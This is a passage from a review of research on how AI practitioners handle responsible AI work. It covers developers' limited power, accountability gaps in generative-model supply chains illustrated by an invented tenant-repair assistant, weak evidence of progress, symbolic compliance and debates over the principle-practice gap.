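What caused the differences is much harder to say. Of the 90 women in the sample, 69 were Black, only seven were white, and 66 lived in the Global South. Of the 94 men, 63 were white and 82 lived in the Global North. Comparing the women with the men therefore largely means comparing Black women in Africa with white men in Europe and North America.

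Olson and colleagues tested combinations of gender and region. Women and men in the Global South both reported more influence on products than women in the Global North did. Gender alone can't explain that, though the sample had only 12 men living in the Global South. The researchers suggest that the South African respondents' workplaces may reflect Ubuntu, a philosophy of communal responsibility, but they didn't measure this.

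The results seem to contradict the interviews in which American ethics workers said speaking up was riskiest for people from marginalised backgrounds. But a Black woman at an American technology company is usually in a small minority, whereas most people in South Africa are Black. The survey also asked about feeling valued and having influence, not about punishment.

People who raised concerns more often also reported more influence on the product (a rank correlation of 0.585, which is strong for a survey of this kind). Olson and colleagues think people may stop raising concerns when nobody listens. Seniority could also explain the correlation, because senior staff have more chances to speak up and more influence on the product.

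### Denial or lack of power?

This could mean that developers are denying a responsibility they have, or that they are correctly describing how little power they hold.

The engineers in the 2023 study by Widder and colleagues accepted responsibility and spoke up. Some of them succeeded with bugs and small changes, but they had much less success when a concern threatened revenue or the purpose of the business. On those questions, developers seem mostly right that they have little power, even allowing for the greater willingness of people with a grievance to answer the survey. This suggests that denial of responsibility is not the main problem.

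The 2022 interviews suggest that lack of power is only part of the explanation, because many developers don't recognise some of the decisions they do control as ethical. Data scientists, for example, decide which records to discard without a client telling them, but a developer who calls the model a neutral tool has little reason to ask whom that choice affects. The charge of denial has some force here, although "denial" may be too strong a word if developers haven't noticed the ethical issue.

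Having little power doesn't remove all responsibility. An engineer who can't stop a harmful product still decides whether to work on it. That decision is much harder for someone whose visa depends on the job, which is a reason to blame them less, though it doesn't reduce the harm the product does.

Training can help with the decisions that developers control. Of the 40 developers in the 2022 interviews, 11 had received no ethics training, and only one had taken a university course devoted to ethics. Training at work mostly covered research integrity, privacy and data security. Everyone who was asked thought developers should have ethics training, but they preferred to learn during ordinary work, with help from experts. For the loan model, that might mean asking, each time someone deletes a column, who would be worse off. Training would have done little to help the flood-insurance engineer,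 who had already seen the problem and proposed a solution.

He needed someone with the authority to overrule his manager, and protection from being fired. A protected channel, through which staff can report a concern without punishment, could provide both. Anonymity alone would often not be enough, because in a team of five the details of a report may reveal who wrote it. The channel would also have to cover concerns outside the company's AI ethics principles, or staff could not use it to report worries about military use. One respondent's company had a simpler protection, a rule that nobody had to work on software for the military.

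An internal channel for raising concerns is of little use to someone who works at a payday lender and objects to payday lending itself. One engineer thought such concerns belonged with legislators or the courts.

Giving developers a veto would also increase their power, but the public might not like the results. Selling and Strimling (2026) find in *Shaping AI from within* that AI developers' values and political outlook differ significantly from the public's. Many of the developers interviewed in 2022 also thought that people in their role should not make such decisions alone.

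## What is different for teams that build on generative models?

A data scientist who builds a lending model can usually inspect the training data and change the model, but a team that builds a product on a generative model bought from another company often can do neither. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether earlier findings about documentation, accountability and company politics hold for such teams, because most of the 161 studies they reviewed concern models that predict or classify.

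### Judging text instead of decisions

Suppose a non-profit housing association buys an assistant that summarises tenants' messages about repairs, and staff use the summaries to decide whom to visit first. (The product and its figures are invented.) One tenant writes that water is running into the ceiling light. Another, still learning English, apologises for the trouble, says water "come in lamp" and asks for somebody to look. The assistant summarises the first message as "Water entering light fitting, electrical danger" and the second as "Tenant asks for someone to look at a lamp". An electrician visits the first tenant that afternoon and the second a week later.

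The bank in the earlier loan example could count approvals, but the housing association must first decide what to measure. It could check whether each summary mentions the danger, is respectful in tone, or is factually correct, and a summary may pass one check and fail another. The assistant may also summarise the same message differently on another day.

It is also hard to identify the affected groups. The association may not record anyone's first language, and the difference that matters could instead be dialect, dyslexia or a habit of apologising. The product can also harm people who never use it, such as a neighbour a summary wrongly blames for a leak.

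According to Deng and colleagues, practitioners in recent studies struggled to define and assess "fair output" because a generative model can produce so many different things and it is unclear whom its outputs affect. Teams working on chatbots had trouble using existing toolkits to assess false statements, emotional manipulation or an inappropriate tone. They wanted to test whole conversations, which fairness software made for classifiers mostly can't do. If the repair assistant also gave each message a priority label, the association could still compare those labels across groups with an ordinary fairness metric, provided it knew who belonged to which group.

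### Where a complaint gets stuck

An AI supply chain is the series of companies that contribute data, models, software or computing power to a product. Four organisations shaped the repair assistant.

| Organisation | What it did | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data company | Paid people to rate sample answers | Its ratings | Its guidelines for future ratings |
| Model company | Trained the language model | The model and its training data | The model |
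| Software company | Wrote standing instructions for the model and added a filter for offensive language | Its own instructions and filter | Both of these, or its choice of model |
| Housing association | Added an instruction to keep summaries under 12 words | Tenants' messages, the summaries and its own instruction | Its instruction, or whether to use the product |

A tenants' group notices the pattern and complains. The association can see that the summaries differ but not why, so it forwards the complaint to the software company. The company asks for the messages, but the association refuses because the messages contain names, addresses and health details. So the company writes 50 test messages, runs them through its own version of the product and finds no clear difference.

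It now suspects the model. The model company replies that the model passed its bias tests and that the contract requires customers to check their own uses. Nobody contacts the data company, whose raters preferred short, confident answers. The electrician is still arriving late when the complaint goes back to the association.

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call the limit of what a company can see of its supply chain its "accountability horizon". A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but little beyond that. A model's supplier can't foresee all its customers' uses, and the customers can't see how the supplier trained and tested the model, so often no single company knows enough about both the model and its use to assess the risk.

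Cobbe and colleagues also argue that large suppliers use take-it-or-leave-it contracts to keep control of their models while disclaiming responsibility for the results. A small customer has little room to bargain, because it needs the supplier far more than the supplier needs it. Cobbe and colleagues' paper is a legal and conceptual argument with no interviews, although Deng and colleagues cite it as if it had documented the problem through them. The argument is persuasive, but it can't establish how often real complaints get stuck.

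According to *Position is Power* (2025), each company in a model's supply chain can give the model standing instructions, known as a system prompt, but can see only its own. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make a failure hard to trace and each company can plausibly blame another. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations pass imperfectly from one company to the next, which can cause misunderstandings.

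*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists three reasons why the organisation using a system may not know about a risk. Suppliers may keep quiet about it, probably to protect commercial secrets, or they may not have noticed it. The risk may also appear only when parts from different companies work together, as happened with the repair assistant. Somebody could test the assistant on 100 dangerous faults, each described once in fluent and once in hesitant English, and count the summaries that mention the danger.

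| Instructions in use | Fluent messages | Hesitant messages |
|---|---|---|
| The software company's only | 97 | 95 |
| The software company's plus the 12-word limit | 94 | 68 |

The software company was right that its own version worked about equally well for both. The word limit forces the model to leave something out, and it more often leaves out the danger when a message opens with an apology and a request. The association unknowingly caused the fault, although a model trained on more hesitant English might have avoided it.

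The association could have discovered this alone, because it has the messages. It could have rewritten the hesitant ones in fluent English, run both versions through the product, and repeated the test without the word limit. In the 2018 interviews by Holstein and colleagues, an engineer wanted to test an essay-scoring system in a similar way but had no tool for rewriting the essays. A generative model can now do the rewriting, as long as somebody checks that the meaning stays the same. If the fault had been in the model, however, the association could have proved the problem existed but not fixed it.

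### Whose job is it?

People also decide for themselves where their job ends. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but thought that dealing with it was usually somebody else's job.

The researchers partly blame modularity, which means dividing software into parts that a developer can use without knowing how they work inside. This makes large projects manageable, but it also encourages developers to ignore whatever lies outside their own part. One engineer, who built demonstrations of machine translation from existing components, didn't take full responsibility for those components. He expected the client who deployed a translation service to answer for any bias. In Australian interviews published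 in 2020, an interviewee compared AI work to making guns for an army. A participant in this study described a more distant role, comparing himself to someone who built a machine for making pipe, which somebody else then used for gun barrels.

Ethics work could also be missed as it passed between colleagues. At one company, software engineers often filled in the ethics assessments, although a user-experience researcher thought it might help if someone who talked to customers did it. Elsewhere, teams had contractors write model cards.

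Some developers did look beyond their own part. One team removed pieces of its face-detection software that would have made it too easy to identify people. In another case, a client asked a computer-vision team for "object tracking". An engineer who watched the training videos saw garment workers on shifts from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would record their breaks as time spent doing nothing. Her team kept putting the project off until the client lost interest. She recognised the problem because she had seen the training data, and a team that buys a finished model usually can't see the data it was trained on.

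Widder and Nafus suggest that customers could routinely ask suppliers how they obtained their data and what they paid the people who labelled it. They also propose model cards that each company in the chain can add to. The housing association could then record that a 12-word limit hides dangers in some messages, and the software company's next customer would know.

The paper appeared two months before ChatGPT, so its interviews can't describe the current market for generative models, but *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) draws on them to explain how modular work spreads responsibility. The interviewees felt that the range of possible uses narrowed, and their control grew, as a component came closer to a finished product. This may be less true of generative products. Tenants can type anything into a repair assistant, for example, so even the last company in the chain can't foresee everything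 it will have to handle.

### Trust without inspection

Organisations that can't inspect a model have to rely on its supplier to some extent. For *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain* (2025), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 71 people in and around 12 private organisations that supplied or used large language models (LLMs), generative models that produce text. The interviewers asked about daily work and did not raise trust directly.

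Two-thirds of the organisations that bought these services expressed distrust. Those in banking, insurance and pharmaceuticals wondered about privacy and errors. A consultant at one supplier said that, before buying, customers asked whether an assistant would disadvantage employees who asked about their benefits "in a non-standard way", a concern similar to the tenants' complaint.

Customers could also trust generative models without good evidence. An engineer at a supplier said that customers trusted its generative features because they already trusted its older AI products. But a classifier's good record is little evidence that a language model will work well, because the language model can fail in quite different ways. Some organisations relied on a model without trusting it, for instance because they saw no alternative.

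Suppliers in turn depend on their customers. *An Empirical Exploration of Trust Dynamics in LLM Supply Chains* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same interviews, describes suppliers who trusted customers to keep to the intended uses and perhaps add safeguards. One organisation trusted its employees to report offensive outputs internally instead of discussing them on social media. Internal reporting protects the organisation's reputation, but the model company won't learn about the fault unless someone passes the report on.

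People throughout the chain worried about being blamed. Seven participants feared losing their jobs over a problem with the technology. One person who used a language model for their own business expected that "the big companies are probably gonna blame me".

The interviews cover suppliers better than buyers. One supplier employed 34 of the 71 participants and another employed 14, while the nine buying organisations provided 19 between them. "Two-thirds" of the buyers therefore means about six organisations, some represented by a single person. The researchers began recruiting through their professional contacts, and three of the five researchers worked for ServiceNow, which sells software built on language models.

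### New work for designers and auditors

Generative models also change what designers do. Deng and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2023) found that user-experience practitioners turned what they learned from people's use of language models into requests engineers could act on. This helped teams make the outputs easier to understand and give users more control. For the repair assistant, a designer might show staff the original message beside the summary, or let tenants correct the summary before anyone acts on it.

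According to the same review, designers and policy staff found generative systems more opaque than earlier classifiers. Designers in particular struggled to make a product transparent when they didn't understand what the underlying model could do.

AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with less human direction, are especially demanding to test. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) studied agents that help people shop through conversation. Over four months, they held 15 consultations with three practitioners who had audited AI systems in online retail. They then built a tool in which other AI agents suggest ways to make the shopping agent fail, flag possible failures and draft reports.

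Seventy-one people tried auditing with and without this AI help, and their average success rate at provoking failures was 14.2% with it and 4.0% without. But they often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change, so they used less of their own judgement about what counted as a failure.

Park and colleagues then interviewed four responsible AI practitioners about using the results. The practitioners wanted to evaluate the auditing agents and to know what the audit had covered and whether they could reproduce an attack after a repair. The software company couldn't reproduce a failure without the tenants' messages. Four interviews can identify such needs but can't show how widely other teams share them. Three of the paper's eight authors worked for eBay.

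### Inside the leading AI companies

There is little interview evidence about responsible AI work at the companies that train the most advanced models. Deng and colleagues suggest that the speed and high stakes at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind may create different pressures and lines of responsibility. The 2025 interviews with research scientists at such companies, mentioned at the start, were about automating AI research, so we can't tell from them how a team there would handle the tenants' complaint.

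In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. The letter is evidence that many employees were willing to express concern publicly. But the signatories were self-selected, so we can't use their number to estimate what share of staff agreed, and the letter can't replace interviews about daily work.

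### Which earlier findings carry over?

Teams that build on generative models almost certainly face the same pressure to launch, since it comes from how companies compete and reward people. Some participants in the 2024 report by Balayn and colleagues thought suppliers meant well but couldn't develop meaningful oversight while racing to release language models. Ethics workers who can't delay a classifier are unlikely to be able to delay a chatbot when competitors are about to launch their own.

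The usual fixes are harder to apply for teams that build on generative models. In the survey by Holstein and colleagues, collecting more training data was the most common response to a fairness problem, but a team that buys its model from a supplier often can't retrain it. The team can rewrite the model's instructions, add a filter or change suppliers. It can also redesign the product so that a mistake does less damage, as the image-captioning team did when it stopped having captions distinguish doctors from nurses.

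Tests also go out of date faster, because a supplier may update a language model that hundreds of products depend on. A bank, by contrast, decides when to change its own lending model. Cobbe and colleagues note that customers may not notice the update or be able to assess the system again. The housing association would have to repeat its comparison of fluent and hesitant messages after every update, even if it had changed nothing itself.

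Practitioners who say that somebody else controls the system are more often right when they use a model bought from a supplier. But the association itself chose the word limit, just as the data scientist in the loan example chose to keep the address. A team that suspects its supplier's model of causing a problem should first test the product with the team's own instructions removed.

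## Has practice improved since 2019, and what helped?

Deng and colleagues think practice has improved, although many of the old obstacles remain. In the studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had never connected fairness or explainability with their own work, and some believed their work raised no ethical issues. In later studies, practitioners could usually say why responsible AI mattered, even when it wasn't part of their job.

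Companies have also changed how they organise this work. In early studies, developers discovered biases by chance or started a fairness check after a chat at the water cooler. Studies from 2023 onwards describe dedicated jobs, such as responsible AI engineer or policy analyst, along with steering committees and internal audits. Some companies judge employees partly on the quality of their documentation. Fairness toolkits have also spread. Many participants in the early studies had never heard of them, but several recent studies found practitioners who used them and adapted them to their own projects.

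Some of these claims have much more support than others. The reviewers cite seven studies as evidence of established fairness testing, while more than 120 of their 161 papers report that practitioners, including those responsible for this work, often lack the expertise to do it well. These findings are compatible because a company can introduce a test that its staff don't fully understand. Studies from 2021 to 2025 repeatedly found people who wanted to use fairness toolkits but didn't know the difference between equal opportunity and a comparison of approval rates, the two measures that conflicted in the loan example.

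Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and the tools they discuss include Microsoft's. That is a reason to check the claims of progress carefully, though the reviewers also report many failures.

### Interviewing the same people again

A later study may find more awareness simply because its participants are different people. Interviewing the same people again avoids this problem. Vaast did so, at least in part, for *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (2025), interviewing AI developers in 2020 and again in 2023 about moral ambivalence, the difficulty of deciding what to do when there are reasonable arguments on both sides. According to Deng and colleagues, participants felt that people had come to treat AI ethics as more important by the second round.

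It is uncertain how many people were interviewed in both 2020 and 2023. Deng and colleagues describe follow-up interviews with the same 26 practitioners, but Vaast reports 55 interviews in 2020 and 43 in 2023. Both accounts can be correct if 26 people took part in both rounds, which would mean that 29 took part only in 2020 and 17 only in 2023, assuming one interview per person per round.

So more than half of the first group would be missing from the second round, and those who agreed to talk about ethics again may have cared about it more than the others. The 26 were also describing a change they had noticed around them. ChatGPT had come out between the two rounds, so they were bound to hear more about AI in 2023, including its ethics. The study was about how developers experience and handle moral doubt, so it is better evidence about their attitudes than about whether their products had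 become fairer.

### Repeating a survey

Deng and colleagues also rely on *Technical challenges and perception* (2023), in which Oldfield asked new respondents the survey questions from Holstein and colleagues. They quote a remark about "a general move within the practitioner community to prioritize fairness". Oldfield wrote only that the results "could indicate" such a move, and added that people's main reasons were to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Oldfield concludes that, overall, "very little has changed".

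| Share of respondents who | Oldfield's result compared with the Holstein survey |
|---|---|
| Treated fairness as a priority | Higher |
| Had some control over data collection | Slightly higher (65% before) |
| Considered fairness when collecting data | Lower (58% of those with control before) |
| Had measures for monitoring fairness | About the same, at 30% |
| Had found a possible fairness issue | Higher (49% before) |
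| Learned about issues from users after release | Lower |

Oldfield reads the rise in fairness issues as a sign of little progress. The rise could also mean that teams are testing more and so finding more issues. The last row of the table also suggests this, because teams that catch problems earlier will hear about fewer of them from users.

But only 21 people replied, although Oldfield advertised the survey to more than 2,000. The 45% who said they prioritised fairness were therefore about nine people, and Oldfield ran no statistical tests. Half the respondents worked for companies with fewer than 250 employees, while the Holstein survey reached many more people at very large firms.

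The dates are a bigger problem for the reviewers' argument. They list the paper under 2024, the year of the journal issue, but the journal received the manuscript in September 2022, and the text calls the work a 2021 study. The respondents therefore answered during the years the reviewers describe as a time of low awareness, and their answers can't be evidence of a change that began in 2023.

Oldfield ran a second survey, about how people perceive AI. Some practitioners were willing to take it after refusing the first because their employers might dislike the answers. Of the respondents who worked on AI products, 84% said they considered fairness during development, and the group's answers were generally more favourable than those in the first survey. The questions weren't identical, but Oldfield advertised both surveys through the same channels. If these two surveys can differ this much,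 the differences between Oldfield's results and the 2018 results could easily come from who answered.

### Did practice change, or did the studies?

Researchers now often recruit people who already do this work. Deng and colleagues cite Smith and colleagues (2025) as evidence that fairness testing is established, but that study was of practitioners who specialised in AI fairness. They would be unlikely to say that nobody at their company tested for it.

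Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 practitioners test for fairness in both 2019 and 2024. A researcher who interviews 20 practitioners chosen at random in 2019 will find about one who does. A researcher who advertises in 2024 for people with experience of fairness testing may fill all 20 places with them. A reader comparing the two studies would think that testing had gone from rare to universal, although nothing had changed.

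Recruitment can't explain all of the apparent progress, because researchers can only recruit specialists if companies employ some. In late 2019, many of the practitioners Rakova and colleagues interviewed were still doing responsible AI work as volunteers. The growth of paid roles is probably the best-supported sign of progress.

The claim about awareness is weaker, because the vocabulary has spread. In the 2018 interviews, some product managers didn't at first recognize their own stories as fairness problems. A manager who had since taken a company course would probably recognize them right away, and a researcher would record more awareness even if the product were no different. Employees also have a reason to tell an interviewer that they know about a policy once their company has announced it.

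Awareness could also appear to rise only because later studies included more Europeans. Studies of European practitioners consistently report higher awareness than studies elsewhere, and participants often link this awareness to the General Data Protection Regulation. The reviewers give participants' countries for the whole period, not year by year, so readers can't check whether the share of Europeans grew.

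Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging picture by watching people at work. For the formative study in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, they spent about 22 hours in meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation between April and November 2023. The organisation had a governance team that provided templates, step-by-step instructions and training. Yet in the project meetings that team attended, responsible AI came up only once, in passing. One data scientist filled in the parts of a template that helped with her immediate task and skipped those on fairness and validation.

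The study covered only one organisation, and the researchers could take notes but not record the interviews. Still, if they had interviewed only the governance team, they would probably have heard about a successful new process.

### Do the tools work?

Builders of responsible AI tools, such as fairness toolkits, design guides and documentation templates, rarely measure whether their tools change how teams build AI. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) examined 37 publications that discussed evaluations of 27 tools. Most of the evaluations were small laboratory studies of how easily people could use the tool. Few dealt with effectiveness, which Berman and colleagues define as how far using a tool causes the desired outcome in a particular setting.

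In a usability study of a form for documenting datasets, researchers can measure how long people take to complete it and whether they understand the questions. To show that the form is effective, researchers would have to establish that teams misuse data less often because of it. This takes longer and requires a definition of misuse.

Berman and colleagues point to education as a field that takes such questions more seriously. The US Department of Education set up the What Works Clearinghouse to assess studies of new curricula and other teaching methods, so schools can see which methods have good evidence. Berman and colleagues looked only at public documents, so companies may have better evidence about their own tools, but a team choosing a tool can't use results that another company keeps secret.

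One experiment did measure an effect on practitioners. Nahar and colleagues wanted to reach people with no particular interest in responsible AI, because earlier tests had probably attracted those who already cared. They used a language model to write stories about unexpected harm from the kind of system each participant was building. In one story, maintenance software keeps delaying repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift eventually breaks down and traps the one employee who depends on it.

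Twenty-nine practitioners, most without a special interest in the subject, took part in the main test. Those who saw these stories spent 10 times more time looking for possible harms than those who saw ordinary ones, and they found five times as many new categories of harm. It is unclear what a team with a launch date would do with the longer list. Dramatic stories might also make people overlook duller, more common faults.

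Rattay et al. (2025) found that people using an ethics toolkit had to cope with anxiety and frustration as they became more aware of difficult moral situations. This will probably be worse at companies where nobody has the authority to fix the problems practitioners notice.

### Checklists and learning from colleagues

A checklist should prompt a team to ask the right questions at the right time, even when nobody on the team is an expert. In 2020, Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with practitioners. According to Deng and colleagues, teams rarely used such checklists in their daily work at the time. In a 2024 study, Madaio and colleagues saw data scientists and product managers rewriting checklist items for their own projects and building them into their usual tools.

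For the loan model, a general item such as "check for unfair outcomes" could become "before release, compare approval rates and true positive rates for groups A and B, with and without the address". A data scientist would then know what to do and when. This rewriting takes time, though, and a team that can change a checklist can also remove the awkward questions. Deng and colleagues present the 2024 study as evidence that practitioners use checklists more than before, but that doesn't show that their products became fairer.

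More than 100 of the reviewed papers say that existing tools and guidelines are too abstract for real projects, but only 19 propose something for a particular application, field or stage of development. Farsight, which another group of researchers designed with 10 practitioners in 2024, is a more specific tool. It helps people think about possible harms while they are still trying out an idea for a product based on a language model.

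Practitioners also learn responsible AI skills from mentors, peers and groups of colleagues with similar interests, according to a second 2024 study by Madaio and colleagues. A mentor can explain why deleting the group column is a bad idea just as somebody is about to do it, whereas a course may come months too early or too late. But mentoring takes up the mentor's time, and colleagues can pass on mistakes along with good advice.

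In several surveys, practitioners named a lack of knowledge or training as their biggest difficulty, so better teaching seems worth trying. The 2024 study shows how people learn at work. To find out how much such learning affects what they build, researchers would need to compare their teams with similar ones that had no mentors.

### Review boards and outsiders

Hadley and colleagues (2024) proposed algorithm review boards for companies that develop AI, inspired by the ethics committees that approve research on people. As Deng and colleagues describe it, a board would include people from several departments and from outside the company, and make it clearer who is accountable for a system. Such boards are still rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority, funding or a fixed place in the development process.

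Authority is probably the most important of these. A research ethics committee has influence because a study can't begin without its approval. A board that can only advise is in much the same position as the ethics workers who could recommend changes but not order them.

Companies can also consult the people a system affects, which should reveal problems that developers wouldn't think of. Deng and colleagues report that more teams have involved users in testing since 2023. They also describe a related practice, citing Kallina and colleagues (2025) among others, in which teams work with customer-service staff to include users' complaints in their audits.

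Most of this happens late, after the team has settled the main features. Companies also struggle to recruit people from marginalised groups, partly because of limits on collecting demographic data. Subject experts are expensive and busy, and attempts to involve them failed in two of the reviewed studies because of the budget and timetable.

Complaints are a poor substitute for asking people directly. In the repair assistant example, the tenant who apologised for reporting a leak seems unlikely to complain that the electrician came late. Even if she did, she wouldn't know that a bad summary caused the delay. If the housing association had invited tenants like her to try the assistant before launch, it might have noticed how the 12-word limit affected their messages. This is a good argument for involving people early, but the review cites no measurement of how many faults teams find this way.

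### What persuades managers

Many practitioners try to win support for responsible AI by telling managers that it keeps customers' trust, protects the company's reputation and avoids legal costs later. These benefits are distant and hard to prove, so a request from a customer may be more persuasive. In two studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners said that work on explaining models gained support once managers saw that customers wanted it.

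This approach is limited because the customer is often not the person at risk. A bank that buys a lending model can demand explanations, but the applicants it turns down have no contract with the developer. Hadley and colleagues found that some companies adopted ethical practices only when these suited their business. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), who studied how to get companies to prioritize responsible AI, suggest that practitioners also need a way to raise concerns outside the company when internal channels fail.

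The law can protect people who aren't a company's customers, and it gives managers a reason to act that doesn't depend on their own values. In Oldfield's survey, 68% of respondents gave avoiding legal violations as a reason for prioritising fairness, compared with 60% for ethical responsibility. The most common reason was better products, at 95%. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners often told managers that responsible AI was a condition of doing business in regulated markets. This worked particularly well at companies with strong legal departments.

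A law can have this effect before it applies. Hiring specialists and setting up procedures takes time, so a company that expects new rules in two years has a reason to start now. Practitioners often described preparing early for the European Union's AI Act. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and the rules for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people for loans, were scheduled for later. The review covers studies up to August 2025, so its evidence on high-risk systems concerns rules that companies expected but did not yet have to follow. If lawmakers delay or weaken such rules, managers may lose interest again.

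Comparing Europe with other regions is the closest thing to a test of whether regulation helps. Awareness is higher in Europe, where the data protection law has applied since 2018, and participants name the law as a reason. But culture may also contribute. One study of German start-ups linked practitioners' attitudes to the country's tradition of works councils, which give employees a say in how a company is run.

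Legal pressure doesn't guarantee good work either. Studies in finance, hiring and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply, found companies that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned it to people who knew how to do it. Some of Oldfield's respondents said there was too much regulation to keep track of. Oldfield got the impression that some companies found it easier to pay for public relations after a failure than to work out which rules to follow.

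In Oldfield's second survey, 70% of the 101 respondents didn't know about the UK data protection regulator's guidance on explaining AI decisions. Only about a fifth of the respondents worked on AI products, so the figure is weak evidence about developers. But 60% thought the law should require AI systems to explain decisions about people, which suggests that support for rules can be much more common than knowledge of them.

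### When compliance is only on paper

Much of the reported progress consists of new roles, policies and forms, and a company can have all of these without building better products. Deng and colleagues call this symbolic compliance, where an organisation adopts the procedures regulators expect without necessarily changing its practices. They draw on the legal scholar Lauren Edelman's research on American employers, who responded to anti-discrimination law by expanding their personnel departments and procedures. Courts accepted these as evidence that the employers had taken care, even where their practices hadn't changed. Ari Waldman later found a similar pattern in how companies handle privacy.

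Nahar and colleagues found something similar in 2023 at an organisation where one team filled in its responsible AI templates after finishing the work, solely to show clients that it had complied. A developer there said she would use the templates only if she had to. Requiring her to use them wouldn't make her think hard about the answers.

Forms can still be useful, as the privacy assessments at CSIRO were. A written record also gives other people something to challenge, but its value depends on whether anyone has to act on it.

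In the loan example, a rule could require the data scientist to record, before the launch, that the model without the group column refuses 48 good borrowers in group B. A named manager would then have to accept this result or pay for a better model. Ticking a box marked "fairness considered" after the launch would change nothing. Deng and colleagues recommend rules that would require companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found. A manager could still approve everything without reading it, but a regulator would know which manager to question.

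Measures of a company's progress can have the same weakness. Reuel and colleagues (2025) created a maturity model for responsible AI, a scale for rating how advanced an organisation's practices are. They want companies to govern a system throughout its life instead of only monitoring its outputs. This would cover early choices that most tools miss, such as what to predict and which data to use. But if companies earn credit on a scale for having a policy or a committee, they can improve their rating through symbolic compliance. Rewarding employees for good documentation carries a similar risk, because they can document a fault well without fixing it.

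## Is there a gap between principles and practice?

In 2025 and 2026, several researchers argued against the idea of a principle-practice gap, which assumes that an organisation has settled what it values and that its projects then fall short. The disagreement matters in practice because a team that failed to apply a principle may need a better procedure, but if it applied the principle as it understood it, the procedure will only help it do the same thing more reliably.

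### A failure of implementation

Many published principles are too general to follow without further instructions. In 2020, Schiff and colleagues gave the examples of Google's "Be socially beneficial" and Salesforce's statement that it tests models with diverse datasets. Neither specifies which test an engineer should run or what result is good enough.

They offered five explanations for why such principles seldom reach projects. First, AI's effects are broader than engineers usually consider. An engineer may check one product for physical dangers, while political polarisation can come from many recommendation systems acting together. Second, many people share responsibility. Engineers answer for quality and managers for revenue, but nobody answers for the wider effects. Third, disciplines frame problems differently. An engineer may choose a fairness metric for a criminal sentencing tool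 without asking how judges will use the scores, and a social scientist who sees that problem may propose reforming capitalism, which the engineer can't do. Fourth, there are more tools than most people have time to sort through. A 2019 review found 106 tools and methods. Fifth, the staff who think about consequences often work apart from those who build the system, so they may ban a product that the engineers could have fixed.

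Incentives are missing from this list, although practitioners often complain about them. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a later version of the paper puts them first. Schiff and colleagues saw a company as a set of competing groups, in which real ethical concern exists alongside the wish for profit and a good reputation, and they rejected the idea that companies are simply insincere.

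In *Challenges of Responsible AI in Practice*, Sadek, Kallina and colleagues (2025) sorted the causes into abstract guidelines, conflicting values, missing measures of success, fragmented development, and weak internal advocacy and accountability. The loan model described earlier could have all five problems. "Fair lending" doesn't specify what to measure, and equal true positive rates conflict with equal approval rates. Nobody has agreed on how large a difference is acceptable. The data scientist who deleted the group column may never meet the loan officers, and perhaps no manager will delay the launch.

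This account is attractive because each cause suggests something to try. Schiff and colleagues recommended impact assessments, particularly IEEE 7010, a 2020 standard that covers 12 areas of human well-being, from health to work. A team lists the possible effects of its system, consults users and other people it may affect, and then measures what happens, repeating the process as the system changes. If the team thinks its product might increase air pollution, for example, it has to measure the pollution. Schiff and colleagues, who had helped to develop the standard, conceded that guidance was its weak point because no list can provide a remedy for every harm.

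Rules alone don't close the gap between principles and practice. RAI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the gap as especially wide in regulated fields such as healthcare and law, where it can be unclear what responsible design requires. For example, a hospital may know it has to explain a model's predictions but not how much explanation is enough.

### The trouble with bridges

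Researchers and companies have produced toolkits, guidelines and frameworks for years, but putting principles into practice is still a problem. In *The Gaps that Never Were*, Ruster and Davis (2025) blame the metaphor of a gap, which leads people to build a bridge and, if it fails, to try a better one. They argue that the metaphor assumes separation, linearity and stasis. Applied to AI, these mean that principles and projects exist apart, that work proceeds from principles to projects, and that neither changes in the meantime.

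Ruster and Davis then did fieldwork with three startups that used AI and were working on their principles. None of the assumptions fitted these startups. They developed principles and practices together, in no fixed order, and their values changed with time and circumstances.

A hypothetical startup promises that users control their data. When the first user asks it to delete everything, the startup discovers that it can't remove one person's influence from a model it has already trained. It could retrain the model or rewrite the promise to cover only stored records. Someone looking for a gap between principles and practice would see rewriting the promise as a retreat, but on Ruster and Davis's account, the startup may have learned what its promise involves.

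Ruster and Davis describe principles and practices as parts of one changing process, rather than as separate things joined by a bridge. They consider other metaphors and invite the field to rethink the relationship. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster (2025) borrows an image from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, in which someone steering a ship watches the effect of each turn before making the next.

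Ruster's review also gives a more practical reason not to rely on toolkits. It sorts interventions into four levels, from an organisation's purpose down to a model's parameters. Common barriers, such as a lack of power to act or the belief that technology is neutral, occur at all four levels, but technical tools apply only at some. For example, a fairness toolkit that adjusts a lending model can't give anyone the authority to postpone a launch. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) similarly argues that tools usually fail to address organisational politics, and that researchers should create infrastructures to support ethics work.

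There are still calls for new ways to put principles into practice. *Beyond the Algorithm*, published in June 2026, describes a widening gap between ethical theory and its application, and recommends that practitioners help create tools to close it.

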